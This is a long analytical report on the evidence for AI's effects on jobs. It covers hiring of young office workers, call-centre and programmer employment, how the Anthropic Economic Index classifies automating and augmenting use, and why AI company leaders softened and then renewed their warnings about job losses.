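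At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other work. Advocates of augmentation would expect both findings, but they would also expect users to earn more, and on average users did not. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupation than for other workers, but there were too few of these users to raise the average.

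The Danish records stop before companies had capable AI agents. The comparison also misses anything that affects users and non-users alike. If employers everywhere hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, adopters and non-adopters will look the same.

AI's effect on pay is disputed. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 US occupations between 2015 and 2025 and also found no detectable effect on employment. But they estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most, and by 24.3 per cent among service workers. The second figure is very large for such a new technology, and the Danish records, which follow individual people, show no fall close to that size. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm.

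### Fewer new hires

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. This comparison comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

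The researchers attribute the gap to slower hiring, not layoffs, which may be why it hardly shows in the unemployment rate. The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its old pace. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain some of the gap.

### Young workers

The best-known evidence that people are losing jobs because of AI concerns workers aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. It tracks the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that new ADP customers' employees aren't counted as new jobs.

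The researchers matched each job title to an occupation, ranked the occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Within each age band, they compared employment in the two most exposed groups with employment in the other three.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

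Employment in the whole age group fell by only 1.9 per cent, because less exposed occupations grew, so the 19 per cent figure does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell, but hiring into those jobs fell further.

The study's headline number is now calculated differently. The first version, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 per cent, and an update that November put it at 16 per cent. Both figures came from a statistical model that allowed for each firm's own ups and downs. The 19 per cent figure does not allow for these, so comparing 13 with 19 exaggerates how much things got worse. On the newer measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that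 the model's estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data.

### Other possible causes

Occupations exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, and many need a degree, so something else may have hurt them. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, holding other characteristics constant.

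| Characteristic held constant | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher rates are an obvious possible explanation for the gap. Adjusting for them hardly changes it. Builders, for example, are hit hard when rates rise but have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how the 2022 increases affected office work.

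Earlier over-hiring explains part of the fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. Relative to the least exposed jobs, their employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as office work came through the pandemic better than most work. It has since dropped by about 30 points, leaving it about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs is nearly as large without technology firms and computer occupations.

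Education matters most of the three characteristics. Holding it constant halves the gap, and the gap that remains after allowing for all three could be due to chance. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case holding education constant removes some of AI's own effect. We can't tell from the payroll records which explanation is right.

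ADP's clients are also larger than the typical US employer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024 and found a gap of 2.2 points, with a confidence range from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. The gap in ADP's records for the same period was 13.2 points. Results from the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap above 20 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of the difference. Even so, the 19 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

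Other official data are consistent with the payroll records. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among the most exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. ADP's records show little change in base pay, but they can't show what happens to a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and ends up working in a shop.

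### France, Canada and Denmark

The Banque de France, the French central bank, reported a similar pattern in October 2026. Its *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report on the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for all young workers. When firms hire and fire few people, those looking for a first job suffer most, with or without AI.

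In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among early-career workers in exposed occupations, but the firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence against this, because exposed young workers in their records fared worst in the US states where people use Anthropic's Claude most. The Danish test is better because it identifies which workplaces adopted AI, while states differ in many other ways. But the US records run 18 months later, into a period when AI was much more capable.

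Together, these studies make it fairly clear that employers are hiring fewer young people for office work exposed to AI. AI is probably one reason, but estimates of its contribution range from almost nothing in Denmark to most of a large gap in the United States.

### Automating and complementary uses

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the augmentation claim more directly. They used data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model, and publishes the results by task. They scored each occupation for automating use and complementary use, then looked at how employment had changed.

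Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations where AI was used more to automate work. For each standard deviation (a measure of spread) above the average in automating use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less, or about 8 points less with later data from Anthropic. Using AI to complement workers had no clear link to employment growth among young workers, but it was linked to about 2.4 points more growth among those aged 41 to 49.

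This evidence supports a narrower claim than the usual one that AI will augment workers, not replace them. Where people use AI as a helper, employment has grown slightly for older workers and held steady for young ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experienced staff have knowledge from practice that AI can't easily copy, while beginners mostly have what they learned in formal education. They call the evidence for this explanation suggestive.

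### Call centres

AI can do much of the work in customer support, and the job doesn't require a licence. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who move on find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

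Tools that help agents could explain a fall of this size without software that handles customers alone, though companies now sell that too. If every call centre got the 14 per cent productivity gain that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured among support agents, and customers brought no more issues, employers would need about 12 per cent fewer agents. A fall of 5.3 per cent could mean that only some employers have adopted AI or that the number of issues has grown.

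Job growth in the Philippines seems to contradict Revelio's finding. The country's contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association, The Straits Times reported in November 2026. But that figure includes office work other than customer calls. A company that needs fewer agents may also move the remaining jobs from Ohio to Manila, so that AI and offshoring both reduce jobs in rich countries while Filipino employment grows. The growth is evidence that demand for human agents has not collapsed, but it is weaker evidence that AI augments them, since low wages may explain it just as well.

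According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, employment has fallen among young US customer service representatives since ChatGPT's launch, while it has stayed stable or grown among older ones.

### Radiologists

People who expect AI to complement workers often cite radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised against training any more of them, but they are now busier and better paid than ever, according to Brookings, even though AI can already outperform doctors. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average.

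Three things protect radiologists' jobs. Ageing patients and faster scanners mean more scans, so demand has grown along with productivity. Reading images is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which it took up just over a third of radiologists' time, and they spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and talking to patients and other doctors. Finally, the FDA regulates image-reading software, and US law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram.

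Radiologists' continued employment is weaker evidence about AI's effect on jobs than people often suppose, because the law requires a doctor to sign the reports. If hospitals could let software sign reports on normal chest X-rays, they might need fewer radiologists, or they might order more scans. Nobody can tell from the record so far which would happen, because hospitals have had little freedom to try.

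### Programmers

Programmers have neither of the radiologists' legal protections, and AI is very good at their main task. Whether their jobs have declined depends on which job title one counts. The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the number of Americans working as "computer programmers" had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of "software developers" had barely changed. The government defines programmers as mostly writing code to someone else's design, while developers also work out what to build.

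This fits the idea that AI replaces people whose whole job is the task it does well. But the government already expected the programmer category to shrink, and some employers may have just changed job titles. Age also matters within the larger category of software developers. The first version of the ADP study found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its late-2022 peak.

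Causes other than AI are harder to rule out for programmers than for office workers in general. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and borrowing became more expensive. A 2022 change in US tax law also stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs, which made new engineers more expensive. Pay grew slightly faster for young developers who still had jobs than for their older colleagues. This may be because employers stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise.

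Demand for software could still save developers' jobs. Companies want far more software than they could afford in the past, so cheaper code may lead them to start many more projects. So far, this demand has protected experienced developers better than new ones.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a count by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if all the layoffs attributed to AI were in the United States, they would be about 0.3 per cent of the total.

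Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, a practice known as AI washing. Saying that AI has made staff unnecessary sounds modern and efficient, while admitting to hiring too many people or losing customers sounds careless. Amazon's executives gave different explanations for the same cuts. When the company announced 14,000 corporate job losses in October 2025, its head of personnel wrote about how AI was transforming business. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, "not right now", and attributed them to the company's culture.

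Other employers have reasons not to mention AI, since blaming it for layoffs can anger staff and customers and attract politicians' attention. Employers in New York left the state's AI box blank on their layoff forms. The count also omits people whom companies never hired, and most of the change among young workers has come from reduced hiring. The 208,000 could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody knows by how much.

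Official records of who loses work are better evidence because they don't depend on the employer's explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

AI has also created jobs in the short term. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, more than all the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI. But these jobs depend on how fast companies build, and they do little for office workers, such as claims clerks, who can't find work.

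### The old forecasts

| Forecast | Record so far |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of US workers are in occupations at high risk of automation | No such loss, but the figure was never a count of jobs that would go |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Wrong so far |
| Mnuchin, 2017: job losses to AI are 50 to 100 years away | Probably wrong already, if AI explains even part of the fall in young people's hiring |
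| World Economic Forum, 2018: machines will do 42% of task hours by 2022 | Too high: employers put it at 34% in the 2023 survey |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Open until 2030, with unemployment at 4.0% |

Predictions of early mass unemployment have been the least accurate, and predictions that AI would hardly matter for decades have not been much better. Forecasters also misjudged who would be affected first. Obama's advisers expected low-paid workers to face most of the pressure, and Frey and Osborne rated software engineers at low risk. So far the clearest losses are among young people, often with degrees, who are seeking office jobs.

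The forecast that AI will augment workers has done well on total employment. It has done less well on the narrower test of whether jobs, hiring and starting pay in customer support hold up as well by 2030 as they do in work less exposed to AI. Call-centre employment is falling, and young people are finding it harder to get those jobs. In ADP's records, young workers' starting pay shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Pay may still fall, because employers are usually slow to cut wages but can reduce hiring immediately.

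## Who measures how much AI augments work, and how reliable are the figures?

The payroll study that linked automating uses of AI to slower job growth among young workers measured those uses with data from Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and data sets about what people ask Claude to do. People on both sides of the argument about jobs now cite its figures on the split between automation and augmentation.

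### How Anthropic sorts conversations

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first Index paper, explains the method. Claude reads the conversations and the researchers see only totals, which protects users' privacy.

1. The researchers took a million conversations from one week in December 2024. All came from individual free and paid accounts, not business customers.
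2. A small Claude model answered yes or no to whether each conversation might involve a task from somebody's occupation, and the researchers dropped the rest.
3. Claude matched each remaining conversation to one of nearly 20,000 work tasks in O*NET, the US government database that Frey and Osborne used.
4. Claude chose which of five patterns best described how the user worked with it, or "None" if the conversation was unclear.
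5. The researchers grouped two patterns as automating and three as augmenting, and added up the shares.

| Pattern | Group | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automating | Hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document |
| Feedback loop | Automating | Reports what happened, such as a new error message, so that Claude can try again |
| Task iteration | Augmenting | Asks for changes to a draft, such as adding figures to a marketing plan |
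| Learning | Augmenting | Asks for an explanation |
| Validation | Augmenting | Asks Claude to check the user's own work |

People then checked 150 of the labels and judged 136 of them, or 90.7 per cent, to be the best choice. If the other 9.3 per cent all belonged in the opposite group, and all the errors went in the same direction, a reported augmenting share of 57 per cent could really be 48 or 66 per cent. The researchers could read these 150 conversations because users had sent Anthropic feedback about them, so the sample may not be typical.

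The check also covered only whether the label fitted the conversation. A request for an explanation counts as augmenting whether the user is an engineer at work or a student writing an essay. In February 2026 Anthropic classed 42 per cent of conversations on its Claude.ai website as personal and 12 per cent as coursework, which leaves fewer than half for work.

### The results since 2025

| Data from | Automating | Augmenting |
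|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, December 2024 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude.ai, August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| Business traffic, August 2025 | 77% | 12% |

Later rows don't add up to 100 because Claude couldn't classify every conversation. Anthropic has since restated the first row as 41 and 56 per cent.

The business traffic came through the API, the programming interface companies use to build Claude into their own software. A company might use it to sort thousands of invoices overnight, with nobody there to discuss each one. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, attribute the high share of automation to this kind of use. Data from Claude.ai and the API therefore give very different figures for how much AI augments work, and neither represents the whole economy.

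The results also depend on which model labels the conversations. When Appel and colleagues labelled the August 2025 conversations with a newer Claude model, 49 per cent were classed as automating, compared with 45 per cent under the older one. That gap is as large as the fall in automation that Anthropic (2026) reported between August and November. The company concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation, but slower than it had appeared from the August figure.

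Businesses delegated whole tasks in 77 per cent of their uses of Claude, but Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude did so. The figure was a share of uses, so a firm that sent a million requests counted for far more than one that sent ten. Four months later, after augmentation on Claude.ai had risen by five points, Axios ran the headline *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, had told Fortune (2025) that the September report was not meant to draw conclusions about future effects on the labour market.

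For February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a slightly higher share of augmentation on Claude.ai and a sharp fall in automation in API traffic. The marketing news site PPC Land gives the augmentation share as 53 per cent. The fall in automation is hard to interpret because much of the API traffic now comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which breaks a job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. A programmer could therefore hand over more work than before while the measured share of automation fell.

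Anthropic acknowledged a wider version of this problem in its latest release, in June 2026, writing that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI" (Anthropic, 2026). The main text gave no overall split between augmentation and automation. Instead, Anthropic added a label for what each conversation produced and compared how much Claude decided for itself in different products. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The same writer could therefore count as augmented or automated depending on which product they used.

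The boundary between augmenting and automating patterns has also become less clear. In 2025 Anthropic's example of task iteration, an augmenting pattern, was a user who asked for a better draft of a marketing plan. In June 2026 its example of a feedback loop, an automating pattern, was a user who asked Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. Many readers would put both users in the same group.

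### What the conversation leaves out

If a consultant asks Claude for a complete report, copies it into Word and spends the afternoon rewriting it, the conversation counts as automation because it contains only one request and one answer. Handa and colleagues mention this problem and conclude that the true share of augmentation may be higher.

The opposite mistake, counting replacement as augmentation, is more serious for anyone worried about jobs. If a manager dismisses the company's web designer and then spends an hour refining page designs with Claude, the conversation counts as augmenting because the manager keeps asking for changes, and the designer doesn't appear in it.

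When Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals, a creative director said that a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day was no longer getting the work. Claude doesn't make images, so another company's tool presumably replaced the photographer, but the director could truthfully have called that tool a collaborator.

In the same interviews, 65 per cent of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmenting, whereas 47 per cent of conversations in the Index at the time counted as augmentation. People may improve Claude's answers after the chat ends, in which case the Index understates augmentation. They may also overestimate their own contribution. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and the participants, whom Anthropic recruited through crowdwork sites, weren't the people whose conversations it had counted.

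Measures of how much AI helps the people using it also don't capture its effect on hiring. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report that the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson as staff adopted AI agents. Over the same period, junior posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring, though this doesn't by itself mean that Anthropic hired fewer juniors. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described reduced hiring but few layoffs.

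### The 78.7 per cent figure

In April 2026 two computer scientists at Savitribai Phule Pune University in India used the Index to argue against the idea of AI as a "job killer". Their paper, *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026), analysed the Index's data on 3,364 tasks and reported that 78.7 per cent of interactions were augmentation and 21.3 per cent automation. Anthropic had never reported an augmenting share above 57 per cent.

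Most of the difference comes from feedback loops, which Anthropic counts as automating and Jadhav and Danve count as augmenting. Jadhav and Danve put feedback loops at 32.5 per cent of interactions. Counting these as automating changes their split from mostly augmenting to 53.8 per cent automating and 46.2 per cent augmenting.

Jadhav and Danve describe feedback loops as people refining the AI's output. Handa and colleagues found that nearly all feedback loops were about coding, with the user repeatedly passing error messages back to Claude. A programmer doing this is still involved, but mostly to relay errors, and coding agents can now run the program and read the errors themselves. Anthropic's grouping therefore seems better for judging whether a person is needed.

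Regrouping doesn't explain the whole difference. Subtracting directive conversations from Anthropic's automating totals for Claude.ai puts feedback loops at roughly 10 to 16 per cent, less than half of Jadhav and Danve's figure. They may have counted every task equally, however often people used Claude for it, but they don't explain their weighting. Weighting can change the result a lot. If 900 conversations about one task are all automating, and 100 conversations spread over nine other tasks are all augmenting, then augmentation makes up 10 per cent of conversations and 90 per cent of tasks.

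Even if the 78.7 per cent figure were right, it wouldn't show that jobs are safe. Jadhav and Danve used no employment figures, leaving those for later work, and payroll records from the same period show fewer young people in exposed jobs. A team of ten support agents who all use AI as a helper would count as fully augmented even if the company cut the team to seven the following week.

Their second argument is that AI does worst at the skills that matter most in exposed jobs, such as reading and listening. They tested four models on 263 written tasks and scored the answers by features such as length, structure and words that suggest reasoning, without checking whether the answers were correct. The models scored higher on hard tasks than on easy ones, which Jadhav and Danve acknowledge is a side effect of rewarding long answers. The link they report between low scores and exposed jobs is weak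 enough that it could be due to chance. They warn that better models could quickly shift the balance towards automation.

### Asking workers and experts

In the 2025 study *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a Stanford team led by Yijia Shao asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs, rather than counting what people did with one company's product. Workers described their work in a recorded interview, then rated how much they wanted AI to take over each task. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how far AI could do each task.

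Both groups also used a five-point scale of human involvement. At the lowest point the AI does the whole task alone, at the middle point the AI and the person are equal partners, and at the highest point the AI can't proceed without the person's constant involvement. The scale is more informative than two categories because it distinguishes a person who approves a finished report from one who writes half of it.

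Workers wanted automation for 46 per cent of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

These results can't confirm or contradict the Index. They describe what workers want and what experts believed was possible in early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the experts' ratings are out of date. Workers' wishes also don't determine the outcome, since employers decide what to buy and whom to keep. But the disagreement between workers and experts is still useful evidence, because if an employer sides with the experts, some workers will lose a part of the job that they wanted to keep, even if the software's usage log looks like augmentation.

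### The dispute at OpenAI

In September 2025, OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard published an analysis that sorted ChatGPT messages into asking (49 per cent), doing (40 per cent) and expressing (11 per cent). These categories don't match Anthropic's. Someone who asks for advice may be learning or replacing a paid adviser.

Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the study, left OpenAI that month. In December WIRED reported that at least two members of the economic research team had left, partly over what sources described as OpenAI's growing reluctance to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. In a parting message, Cunningham had told colleagues that the team was caught between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

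OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson said the team does rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. In a memo to staff after Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it has to take responsibility for solutions as well as point out problems.

Kwon's position is reasonable for a company but awkward for a research team, which might have to hold a finding about job losses until someone has a remedy to announce with it. WIRED relied largely on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check how much OpenAI, or any other company that studies its own product, holds back. Anthropic published the unflattering 77 per cent and releases data that others can reanalyse, so Jadhav and Danve's figure can be checked, but the company still decides what to count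 and when to publish.

### What independent data would have to include

In the case of the dismissed web designer, payroll records would show that the designer left, and Claude's logs would show that the manager began refining page designs. Either record alone is misleading. An outside body, such as a national statistics office, would have to link both kinds of records for thousands of employers, including some that don't use AI.

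The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard shows that researchers can link a survey of chatbot use to official records. Usage logs would improve on a survey because people misremember what they do, but the logs would need to come from several AI companies because no single company's customers are typical. The US Labor Department's AI Workforce Hub could collect such data, but its partners currently choose what to share.

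The labels need outside checking too. Independent reviewers should read a random sample of conversations, including business traffic, and find out what the user did with the answer and who used to do the task. This is difficult because the conversations contain trade secrets and medical worries, and users haven't agreed to let strangers read them. Reviewers could read only the conversations of volunteers, but that sample would be less representative. Relabelling the same set of old conversations whenever the classifier changes would be easier, and would separate changes in how people work from changes in the classifier.

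Finally, the researchers would need a contract that lets them publish without the companies' approval.

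## Why did AI company leaders warn of mass job losses and then soften the warning?

In a July 2026 essay, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, drew on 18 months of company research to argue that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labour market. He did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning since May 2025 that AI could push unemployment as high as 20 per cent. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei. McCrory and Amodei could still both be right, since Amodei's forecast runs to 2030.

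IBM reassured workers in 2017, but by 2025 the heads of the companies with the most capable models were predicting heavy losses of office jobs. Those warnings don't fit a simple story in which the AI industry reassures workers so that it can sell to their employers. In spring 2026 several of these leaders sounded more hopeful, and within weeks one was warning again.

### Altman's forecasts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was worried about jobs before he had an AI product to sell. In 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded, he warned of "a new idle class" and considered a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, as a remedy. In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. Both statements appear in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*. OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous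 systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work".

From 2024 Altman combined these warnings with confidence that people would find new things to do. "A lot of jobs will go away," he said on a podcast in June 2025, but he did not believe that people would ever run out of new things to do (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). He also said in 2025 that AI agents could leave some areas of the labour market "totally, totally gone". On 11 March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference that the next few years would bring "a painful adjustment" and that he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*).

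In spring 2026 Sam Altman posted on X that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not build "entities to replace them", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. On 26 May he told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that he cited no job figures. He also said mass job losses "still may" happen.

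In October, Altman told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI would take over "wide swaths" of current jobs entirely, though more slowly than many people expect, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026). His long-term view had therefore hardly changed, and in May he withdrew only a forecast of how soon the losses would come.

### Amodei's forecasts

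Amodei gave his best-known warning in May 2025, when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. He said companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" this prospect. In a long essay in January 2026, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and also told readers to avoid "doomerism".

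On 5 May 2026, sitting beside JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, he offered a more hopeful account, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes. If AI automates 90 per cent of a job, Amodei said, people do the other 10 per cent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. The arithmetic comes from Amdahl's Law, a rule in computing that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. If a worker once spent a tenth of the week on the part that AI can't do, and now spends the whole week on it, output rises by

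1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

This claim is about productivity, but employment also depends on how much customers buy. Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. For jobs to hold steady, customers must buy ten times as much. By Bessen's formula, a team of ten would shrink to about three if the elasticity of demand were 0.5. The argument also holds only if AI remains unable to do the last 10 per cent of the work.

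Amodei raised some of these doubts himself. He said AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". He also said companies could either do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with what they had, which "requires creativity".

About five weeks later, Amodei made the caveat his main point. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In a footnote he warned that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox. He proposed wage insurance, which Obama's advisers had also wanted, and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. He also suggested a basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, if AI permanently reduced demand for labour. According to Fortune (2026),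 Anthropic committed $200 million at the same time but gave few details.

Anthropic and Amodei kept warning through the autumn. In September Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that a fifth of white-collar jobs could disappear within four years. In early December Amodei said the risk to jobs might require companies to deploy AI more slowly, according to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026).

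News reports made Amodei's retreat in May look larger than it was. He had warned about the loss of half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, but Rogelberg reported this as half of all white-collar jobs, and *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reported it as all white-collar jobs. Rogelberg also wrote that Altman and Amodei were both admitting they had been wrong, but only Altman did so in the quoted remarks.

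The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, divides the jobs debate into two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how many new jobs the economy will create and how quickly. It lists both men among "the alarmed". The questions help explain how someone can sound pessimistic about jobs one month and optimistic the next. Altman said in May that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, so he had changed only his answer to the second question.

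### Did the job figures change their minds?

Altman says events proved him wrong, but the job figures had changed little between his gloomy speech in March and his cheerful interview in May. US unemployment was low throughout, and the Yale researchers had already found little disruption in 2025. The most worrying evidence was about entry-level office workers, the group he mentioned.

Altman gave a better reason in a CNBC interview, reported in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*. He said he had underestimated how "jagged" the models would be, meaning they do some things extremely well but supervise long, complex work badly. McCrory makes the same point about Claude, noting that people do not use it for all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET. This is a sensible reason to expect jobs to last longer, but it may not hold for long. In March,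 Altman had predicted that agents would very soon handle tasks lasting days or weeks, and METR's November results suggest that they can handle software tasks lasting days.

Altman also told CNBC that among the companies he knew, those that had adopted AI most were "also the ones hiring the most". Fast-growing companies tend to hire and buy new tools at the same time, so this pattern doesn't show that AI caused the hiring. The Danish study found no such pattern.

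Job data explain Amodei's statements even less well. McCrory's reassuring figures came from Amodei's own company, and Amodei had resumed his warnings a month before McCrory published the figures. Amodei bases his argument on what he expects AI to become, so low unemployment today does little to refute it.

### Share sales, voters and rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that might reach $1 trillion each. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* cites unnamed analysts who thought pension funds and asset managers prefer stability to talk of an apocalypse, and that a company seen as a cause of mass unemployment could attract regulators. The timing of Altman's interview fits this explanation, since he gave it a week after Reuters reported that OpenAI would soon file confidentially for a share sale.

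Statements by two other executives help test this explanation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate the tasks of accountants, lawyers and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. In June he said he had meant that AI would help people complete tasks, not replace their roles. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has consistently predicted that AI will create more jobs than it destroys.

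| | Position on jobs in 2026 | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Softened in spring | Preparing to sell |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Softened in May, warned again in June | Preparing to sell |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | Softened in June | Already listed |
| Huang, Nvidia | Hopeful throughout | Already listed |

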